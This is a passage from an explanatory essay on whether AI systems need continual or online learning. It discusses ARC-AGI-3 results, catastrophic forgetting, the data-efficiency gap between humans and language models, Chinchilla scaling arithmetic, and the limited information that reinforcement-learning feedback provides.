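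Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. Twenty-five games are public, for demonstration. The official scores for AI models come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private, which are harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

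Ten members of the public tried each candidate game without preparation. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished every level. So its statement that humans can solve all the games means some people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. The median attempt across all candidate games took 7.4 minutes.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

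$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above human performance. The baseline is roughly the median of the people who finished the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the foundation stops an agent at five times the baseline to save money. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an agent that finishes only the first three, with twice the human number of actions, gets

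$$\frac{1+2+3}{15} \times 0.25 = 10\%.$$

This penalizes careless exploration. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, the score counts only actions in the game, not reasoning or other computation between moves. A system can think for an hour before pressing a key without affecting its score. The test therefore measures how much an agent learns from each action, but not how much thought it needs.

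At the launch in March 2026, all the leading models did extremely badly. A score of 0.5% is what an agent would get if it finished only the first level of every five-level game, with almost four times the human number of actions. Six months later, the best score was above 60% on comparable terms:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 0.1% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.2% |
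| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The July figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September figures come from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The last two rows show the same model on the same day with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, sends back its moves and controls how much of the earlier play is available to the model. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so the foundation uses its score, 62.7%, for comparisons with other models. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing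 the model's context.

An agent would score 62.7% if it finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline. The model's weights stayed the same when the score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. Memory is a plausible explanation for the rise, because a single frame has 4,096 cells and a long game soon fills a model's input. Researchers at Duke University had already found something similar with a harness that let a model write small programs to search its own record of the game. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers developed the harness on a few public games, and the foundation argues that success with such help may reflect the designers' intelligence more than the model's.

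These results count against the fourth claim, at least for short tasks, because the models learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people while their weights stayed fixed. The results are not evidence against the second claim, because the models had been through online reinforcement learning before the test and may have learned to explore from that training.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. A company can generate huge numbers of similar games and train its models on them, which leaves less to work out during the test. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 once used those tests' colour code in its reasoning, although the code wasn't in the prompt. The hidden games are meant to prevent this, but a jump from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months could reflect better exploration in general, more practice with this kind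 of game, or both.

*Schema* (2026) tests a method for working out unknown environments. It had to use the public games because the hidden ones aren't available for general academic use, so outside researchers can't easily check which explanation is right.

### The world is bigger than the agent

The case for changing a model's weights is stronger for a job that takes years than for a game that takes people seven minutes, because the game fits into the model's input and the job doesn't. Sutton and Javed base this case on the big world hypothesis, that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton explained that he considers this obvious because the world contains many other agents. No agent can therefore store a correct policy for every situation, so it has to use rough approximations and should keep adjusting them to the part of the world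 it is in.

A delivery robot might be able to remember only 100 of a city's 10,000 streets. If its developers choose those streets and then freeze its memory, it knows the same 1% of the city wherever it works. If it keeps learning, it can know nearly every street in the district where it is working that month, and replace them when it moves. This advantage requires only that the robot's capacity is small and its work is local, so it holds even if the city never changes.

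But the robot could instead carry a map and look up each street when it needs to. The big world hypothesis is a strong argument for continued learning, but it supports continued changes to the weights only if storage outside the weights can't do the same job.

Javed's best example of something a map can't replace is a physical skill. Some people lose their sense of where their limbs are, and at first they can't walk. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by watching their feet. They have to unlearn something that was true for decades and build a new skill, and it's hard to see how written notes could do that.

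Sonya Huang, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that self-driving cars have learned mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to repeatedly compare the simulator with real roads and correct it. His reply supports the first claim, since somebody has to check the simulator against the world, but the engineers' success also shows that the car doesn't have to do the checking itself.

### What goes wrong when the weights keep changing

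One good reason for developers to freeze a model is catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old knowledge during new training. A network with two weights and output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ shows why it happens. Task A is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), which the weights (1, 1) do. Task B is to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Training on B alone changes only the first weight, so the weights end at (0, 1). The network has learned B, but its output on A has fallen from 2 to 1.

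The weights (0, 2) would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity. It forgot A because the training data for B did not penalize errors on A. If the developers had mixed examples of A into the new data, training would have reached (0, 2). Companies do this with real models, but mixing in enough old data makes every update take a lot of compute.

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. The networks were tested on the task they had just learned, so forgetting doesn't explain the drop.

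Sutton's explanation is that training gradually uses up the variety in a network's random initial weights. The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, kept the networks able to learn by regularly replacing a few little-used units with new random ones. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" by combining such methods with a separate learning speed for each weight, but he and Javed have not yet demonstrated this in a large language model.

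Other researchers have reduced forgetting in language models by changing fewer weights. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a model a large table of memory slots. When it learned new facts, they updated only the slots that these facts used unusually heavily. They then measured how much its score fell on an older set of questions:

| Method | Fall in the score on old questions |
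|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 89% |
| Training a small add-on (LoRA) | 71% |
| Training selected memory slots | 11% |

The model learned the new facts equally well with the last method. This is a large improvement, but the new material consisted of facts, which a model could also look up.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own study notes about a text and then trained it on them. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers when the model could no longer see the text. Accuracy rose to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the text alone. But when the model studied one text after another, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

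According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Google's Titans design has a small memory module that updates its own weights during use whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Titans is therefore a counterexample to any sharp division between learning in the weights and learning in a memory.

### Whether notes and a long memory are enough

The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and improve the system around them. Transformer reports that several models can take in one to two million tokens, and that two million tokens is about 25 novels. Patel mentions the optimists' hope that six months of work might fit in the context window. Six months of text might, but images use more tokens. If every cell of an ARC-AGI-3 frame took one token, two million tokens would hold only 488 frames. Systems can also store records in an outside database and retrieve them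 as needed.

Transformer compares such a system to the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. The comparison is a little unfair, because the game scores show that a model can learn from its notes within a session. But it has to learn from them again in each session, and it must find the right notes among everything it has stored.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks larger systems will become indistinguishable from human learners without any special method. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that somebody would solve the problem "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The methods above make progress on parts of it, but no one has shown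 that any of them lets a model learn one new skill after another for months and keep them all.

Frozen weights also make an agent easier to protect and test, apart from any effect on its competence. If a chatbot learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users might gradually undo its training. The developer would have to test a system that changed every day.

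Companies can avoid some of this by updating in batches. Javed cites the programming tool Cursor, whose autocomplete model learns from the combined data of many users. The developers can check each version before they release it. The theory of learning in a few rounds also suggests that an agent may not need to update after every observation. Javed objects that a single user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others. One user alone doesn't produce enough data for a safe batch.

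## What does the gap in data use between humans and AI models imply?

A single user could teach a model far more easily if the model learned from as few examples as a person does. Patel estimated the difference in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). He assumes that people hear or read about 2,000 words an hour for 15 waking hours a day, which comes to about 200 million words by age 18. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

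If we treat a word as one token, 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much language as a person gets, and 200 trillion is a million times as much. Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold, the top of this range.

People act, ask questions and learn from their own mistakes, while models get most of their data from records. Models may need so much data because they learn passively, in which case active online learning could reduce that need. But people and models differ in many other ways, and we can't tell from the figures which differences matter.

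### What the comparison counts

Patel's figures cover only language, but a child also sees and touches things. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much data the eyes supply. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying about 10 bits per second. The second eye sees mostly the same scene, so the post adds only 20% for it. By this estimate, a child has received about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ bits by age 12. The largest openly documented text collections have about 40 trillion tokens, or $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits at 4 bits per token.

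The result of the comparison therefore depends on what we count. The driving figures below assume an average speed of 30 miles an hour and, for Waymo's self-driving cars, include only the 200 million miles they have driven on public roads:

| What is counted | Person | AI system | System's data as a multiple of the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 200 million words | 10 to 200 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 1,000,000 |
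| Vision to age 12, against text | $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ bits | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits | 1/15 |
| Driving practice | 20 hours | 6.7 million hours | 330,000 |
| Driving, plus 16 years of waking life | 93,000 hours | 6.7 million hours | 70 |

(Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. If we counted those, or the 10 billion miles that Tesla's customers have driven with its software, the last two multiples would be much larger.)

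Counting every bit from the eyes probably overstates how much useful data a child gets. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to work like the brain, replied to the post that people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that need sight. He estimates that vision makes up more than 99% of the brain's sensory input. Patel makes a similar point about deaf people, who get far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully competent adults. The essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, adds that most sensory input is redundant. For example, someone who looks at a screen for an hour receives a huge number of bits but very little new information.

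The person and the model also end up with different abilities. Gwern thinks no living person could come close to the breadth of even a weak language model from 2024. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, but the person and the model differ in performance as well as in data.

The BabyLM contest offers a fairer test by limiting models to an amount of text comparable to the language a child receives. In its smallest English track, a model can train on at most 10 million words of text, about a year of language by Patel's estimate, and can reread that text until it has read 100 million words in total. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare ten leading entries from September 2026, including two of their own. The models picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 67–73% of the time, compared with 50% for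 guessing. On everyday physical reasoning, they scored between 36 and 41, compared with 37.5 for guessing. Current methods can therefore learn some grammar from this much text, but hardly any physical common sense.

### Whether a bigger model would close the gap

Larger networks learn more from each example, so the brain's size might explain the gap. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. But he uses a formula to argue that size can't be the whole explanation.

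The formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models and then a larger one called Chinchilla. They fitted the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts new text, as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The fitted exponents were $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

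Suppose a developer has divided a fixed amount of computing in the best way between parameters and data. Computing is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so 1% more parameters means about 1% less data. At the best division, this swap neither helps nor hurts, which requires

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The parameter term is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of $1 + \beta/\alpha$ before the loss returns to its old level, so the developer can cut the data by a factor of

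$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = \left(1 + \frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5.$$

Patel rounds this to about 10. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and their corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, reduce the saving to a factor of 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used an exponent of 0.353 for both terms, which also gives 7.1. With the original factor of 8.5, a gap of 50,000 shrinks to about 6,000, and a gap of a million to about 120,000.

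This calculation extends the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute grows between the models used to fit it and the models it predicts. The formula also assumes that every token is new, but a huge model with a person's supply of text would have to reread it many times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that larger models overfit faster on repeated data, which means they get better at predicting the training text but worse at predicting new text.

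Better training methods can reduce this problem. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixed the data at 200 million tokens, which happens to be Patel's total for a person. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then penalized large weights up to 30 times more strongly than usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best result, even with unlimited computing.

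Multiplying this by 8.5 gives 44, which is generous because the two savings may overlap. Even at the low end of Patel's range, that leaves a factor of more than 1,000 unexplained. He concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

The calculation doesn't quite show that, because the curve measures how well a system predicts text. Gwern notes that even small, old models such as GPT-2 appear to do this better than people, though people are far better at most other things. So people become competent without ever getting good at predicting text, which means they aren't very efficient learners by the curve's measure. Patel's argument does make it unlikely that more parameters alone would let today's models reach their present loss with a human amount of text, but it can't show whether acting, asking questions or something else makes the difference.

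### The first skill and the next one

Most of a model's training data goes toward abilities it already has before it is given a new task. Learning one more task may take much less data, and the amount depends on where the model stores what it learns.

In-context learning can need very little data. According to the LessWrong post, a leading model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the documentation once.

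Training a new skill into a model's weights takes far more data. Patel reports that AI companies hire hundreds of specialists for each skill, even one as narrow as polishing Word documents, to write examples and explain their reasoning. He says that a model in reinforcement learning attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice. This evidence is his best reply to the objection that evolution and childhood have prepared people to learn. Pretraining prepares a model too, yet the model still needs many more examples than a trained programmer learning a new language.

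Company spending is an imperfect measure of this cost, though. A company may find it worthwhile to buy more data than the minimum a model needs to learn a skill. Its spending also combines the data needed to learn the skill with the data needed to perform it reliably, and a company that sells a product to millions of people may want far fewer mistakes than a beginner makes.

The teenage driver raises the same problem. The LessWrong post describes those few hours of practice as fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pretraining. Byrnes accepts this but replies that no existing algorithm could do the same. If an algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring simulated worlds, watching videos and reading, he thinks somebody would already have used it to build a self-driving car.

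The post concedes that some ideas are missing, but also attributes part of the gap to the car's computer. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has almost 5,000 times as many synapses. The post gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing agent would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has built such an agent, so for now Byrnes's argument holds for current algorithms.

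### What people already know

Prior knowledge clearly explains part of the gap in games. The LessWrong post describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who altered a simple platform game in which players climb ladders and avoid monsters. They replaced familiar objects with plain blocks, hid which surfaces could hold a player, or turned the picture on its side. When they masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, people took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of under two, and many resorted to memorising sequences of moves.

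Removing most of these cues hardly affected an artificial agent playing a smaller game of the same kind, because it had never used them. The people in this experiment could still act and explore as freely as before, but less of their knowledge was useful, and they became at least ten times slower. So activity can't explain all of the human advantage in this kind of game.

A commenter on the post cited work by Tsividis and colleagues, whose agent learned Atari-style games with nearly as little experience as people need. The agent had built-in concepts of objects, physics, other agents and goals, which it used to form theories about each game. Another commenter objected that this isn't evidence about deep learning, since the agent wasn't a neural network trained from scratch. That is true, but the result does show that the right assumptions can replace a great deal of data. The agent also explored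 to test its theories, so we can't tell from this result how much it gained from built-in knowledge and how much from active learning.

Patel doubts that evolution could have pretrained the brain the way developers pretrain a model, because the genome is so small. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, so it fits into 750 megabytes, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. The genome may instead specify a good way of learning, including what a child finds rewarding. People would then still have to learn most of what they know during their lives.

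### A better way of learning

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has discovered yet. He guesses that, with the right algorithm, one gaming graphics card could train a system to human level from scratch. The post agrees with him that world models are missing from the training of current language models, but predicts that most savings in data will require extra computing.

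The brain's rule for adjusting its connections is a less promising candidate. According to the post and Gwern, the biologically plausible rules researchers have proposed do no better than backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and often do worse.

The clearest evidence that algorithms matter comes from Atari 100k, a test that gives an agent 100,000 steps of experience with each game, or about two hours of play. EfficientZero V2, which plans with a learned world model, reached a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, where 1 is the human score. An agent called BBF, which has no world model, also passed the human level in 2023, mainly by using larger networks.

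Online learning can therefore be about as sample-efficient as human learning, if we count only steps in the real game. But a few very high scores raise EfficientZero V2's average, and the agent beat the human score in only 15 of 26 games. It did well mostly in games where fast reactions bring frequent rewards. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the player has to search, it scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000. In nine of the games, people beat every deep-learning agent in the comparison.

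The step count also leaves out most of what the agent does with its experience. It replays old games many times and tries out actions in its world model. Byrnes objects to calling this human-like efficiency. His example is AlphaZero, which trained on 40 million games. Even if it had needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns, because people don't practise on that scale even in imagination.

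Finally, these agents learn one game at a time, so their scores are weak evidence about general competence. The scores also don't show that online learning is necessary for these games, because every agent in the comparison learned online. They are relevant to explaining the gap with people, though, because they show that a better algorithm can greatly reduce the experience a network needs without changing who chooses the actions.

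### Better data

Perhaps children need fewer words because the words they hear are better chosen. Parents simplify their speech, and teachers put lessons in order. The post argues that this probably doesn't matter much, since children pick up most of what they know without lessons, and arranging text from easy to hard has brought little improvement in BabyLM.

The contest also lets teams select and rewrite their text within the word limit. Even so, the ten entries that Yang and colleagues compare scored between 40.7 and 42.3 overall. So far, a child-sized amount of text has been far from enough, even with careful preparation.

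Artificial data have reduced the need for ordinary text by more in some experiments. In 2026 work described in the post, Lee and colleagues trained a network on patterns that changed according to hidden rules before training it on any ordinary text. About 160 million tokens of these patterns prepared it better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text, probably because it had to infer a new rule from each example. In 2025, Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to the ones it already had. Adding these documents to the training text gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

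The learner gets these gains from records or from programs that generate data, without acting on the world. If better data explains part of the human advantage, developers can reproduce that part without online learning.

### Choosing what to learn

The remaining explanation is that people choose what to learn. Gwern writes that in theory this "could account for the entire gap", because an active learner's error can shrink exponentially with the amount of data, as in the search for the glue's breaking point.

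The exponent in the Chinchilla formula shows how large this effect could be. A passive learner needs $2^{1/0.28}$, or about 12, times as much data to halve the part of the loss that data can remove, and about 20,000 times as much to halve it four times. An ideal active learner might need only a small, fixed number of extra examples per halving, so it could make up a 50,000-fold gap in data use without being much better at learning in other ways.

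Gwern doubts that humans need less data because they choose it well, since children don't seem to choose very informative data. They may watch one video hundreds of times, and they explore a new game or computer largely at random, where an adult would learn faster by thinking first. His mother told him that he once spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit, just to hear the sound. He asks how he could have been so efficient at learning everything else if he wasted that much time on an event he had already seen thousands of times.

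This doesn't rule out a smaller effect. A child who asks "why?" gets an answer to something that puzzled her, and repetition may teach her more than an observer notices. A commenter on the LessWrong post stresses feedback on one's own mistakes, and predicts that training models mainly on their own behaviour will let them learn from less data. But the studies with yoked learners found that the benefit of choosing depended on what people had to learn, and other people choose most of the words a child hears.

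Even if choosing what to learn from turned out to matter a lot, the learner wouldn't necessarily have to interact with the world. A student in a library decides which book to read next but can't change what is in it. A model could likewise pick the most useful documents from a fixed collection. That would be active learning from records, so the second claim, that the agent itself must interact during training, could still be false.

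All four explanations could be partly right, and nobody has measured how much of the gap each one accounts for. To do so, researchers would have to change one factor at a time, as Dubey and colleagues did with familiar cues. Comparing an adult with a language model can't separate the factors, because the two differ in all of them.

### How little a success or failure reveals

Online training also has an inefficiency of its own. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), compares how much information a model can get from predicting text and from learning whether it succeeded at a task. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

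$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. That is 1 bit if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.08 if it succeeds once in 100 attempts.

A model that learned to reason in the style of OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, might write more than 10,000 tokens before it received feedback on whether its answer was right, so it got less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Ord estimates that longer tasks, such as software projects that take a person an hour or two, may require a million tokens, which lowers the rate to less than 1 bit per million. Predicting text provides about 3 bits per token through most of training, which is at least 30,000 times as much as the reasoning tasks provide and 3 million times as much as the longer ones.

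These are upper limits on what the model could learn. Ord notes that developers can raise them by giving marks for partial success, and that some bits are more valuable than others. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a website contains many bits that help nobody, while a single bit showing whether a program works is nearly always useful to someone who needs the program.

Ord's estimate also counts only the information from a final pass or fail. An agent that searches files and runs programs sees thousands of tokens of output along the way, and it could learn a world model from them, as Dreamer does from images. Other kinds of online learning can therefore extract much more from the same episode.

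Ord's main worry, which he presents as a hypothesis, is that as companies rely more on reinforcement learning, models will improve greatly at the tasks they practise and less at everything else. Pretraining improves many skills at once because text covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind. Reinforcement learning has taken systems past the human level at Go and Atari, but on one task at a time, and DeepMind found that training on one Atari game usually made an agent worse at learning another. If Ord is right, general competence depends mostly on recorded data, and online learning adds depth in chosen areas.

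Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord studied OpenAI's published charts of scores on the AIME mathematics competition. Letting a model think 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, so Ord estimates that a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. Companies could manage the early increases because they began with so little of this training.

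Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these estimates rest on a few points read off charts whose horizontal axes originally had no numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO for the same increase in computing. Online training can be inefficient and still be worth the money, since a company may pay a great deal for an ability that models can't learn from existing records.

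### From inefficiency to necessity

A learner that needs 50,000 times as much text as a person can still succeed if that much text is available, so the data gap is weakest as evidence that models can't become competent from records. It supports the second claim at most in its weaker sense.

People learn actively and need little data, but this doesn't show that activity is the reason, because they also have bodies, larger networks, inherited drives and years of earlier learning. Their example shows that general competence is possible with about 200 million words. But they all acted in the world while learning, so it can't show whether this is possible without acting. Comparisons that keep the learner the same and change only who gathers the data, such as the tandem experiments with Atari, are much better evidence.

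A shortage of records is a valid reason to change how a system learns. Suppose a hospital has 500 records of a rare disease, and its learning system needs 50,000 to choose treatments well. The system can't learn the task from the records it has, but interaction may not solve the problem. If the hospital sees only 50 new cases a year, the system would need almost a thousand years to reach 50,000, unless it could choose treatments that taught it much more per patient. Better prior knowledge or a better algorithm might help sooner. But if the necessary information doesn't exist in any record, as Reed says of buyers' reactions to a new product, somebody has to act to get it, however efficient the learner is.

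Low sample efficiency can be an argument against online learning, because a system that learns less from each attempt has to rely more on records and simulations where attempts are expensive.

This is a problem for the fourth claim, that an agent's weights must keep changing after deployment. Suppose an office assistant completes 1,000 tasks in a month and learns only whether each one succeeded. It gets at most 1,000 bits of feedback, less than the roughly 1,500 bits that Ord estimates a 500-token page provides. To learn its job from experience, such an assistant will have to learn much more from each task than whether it succeeded.
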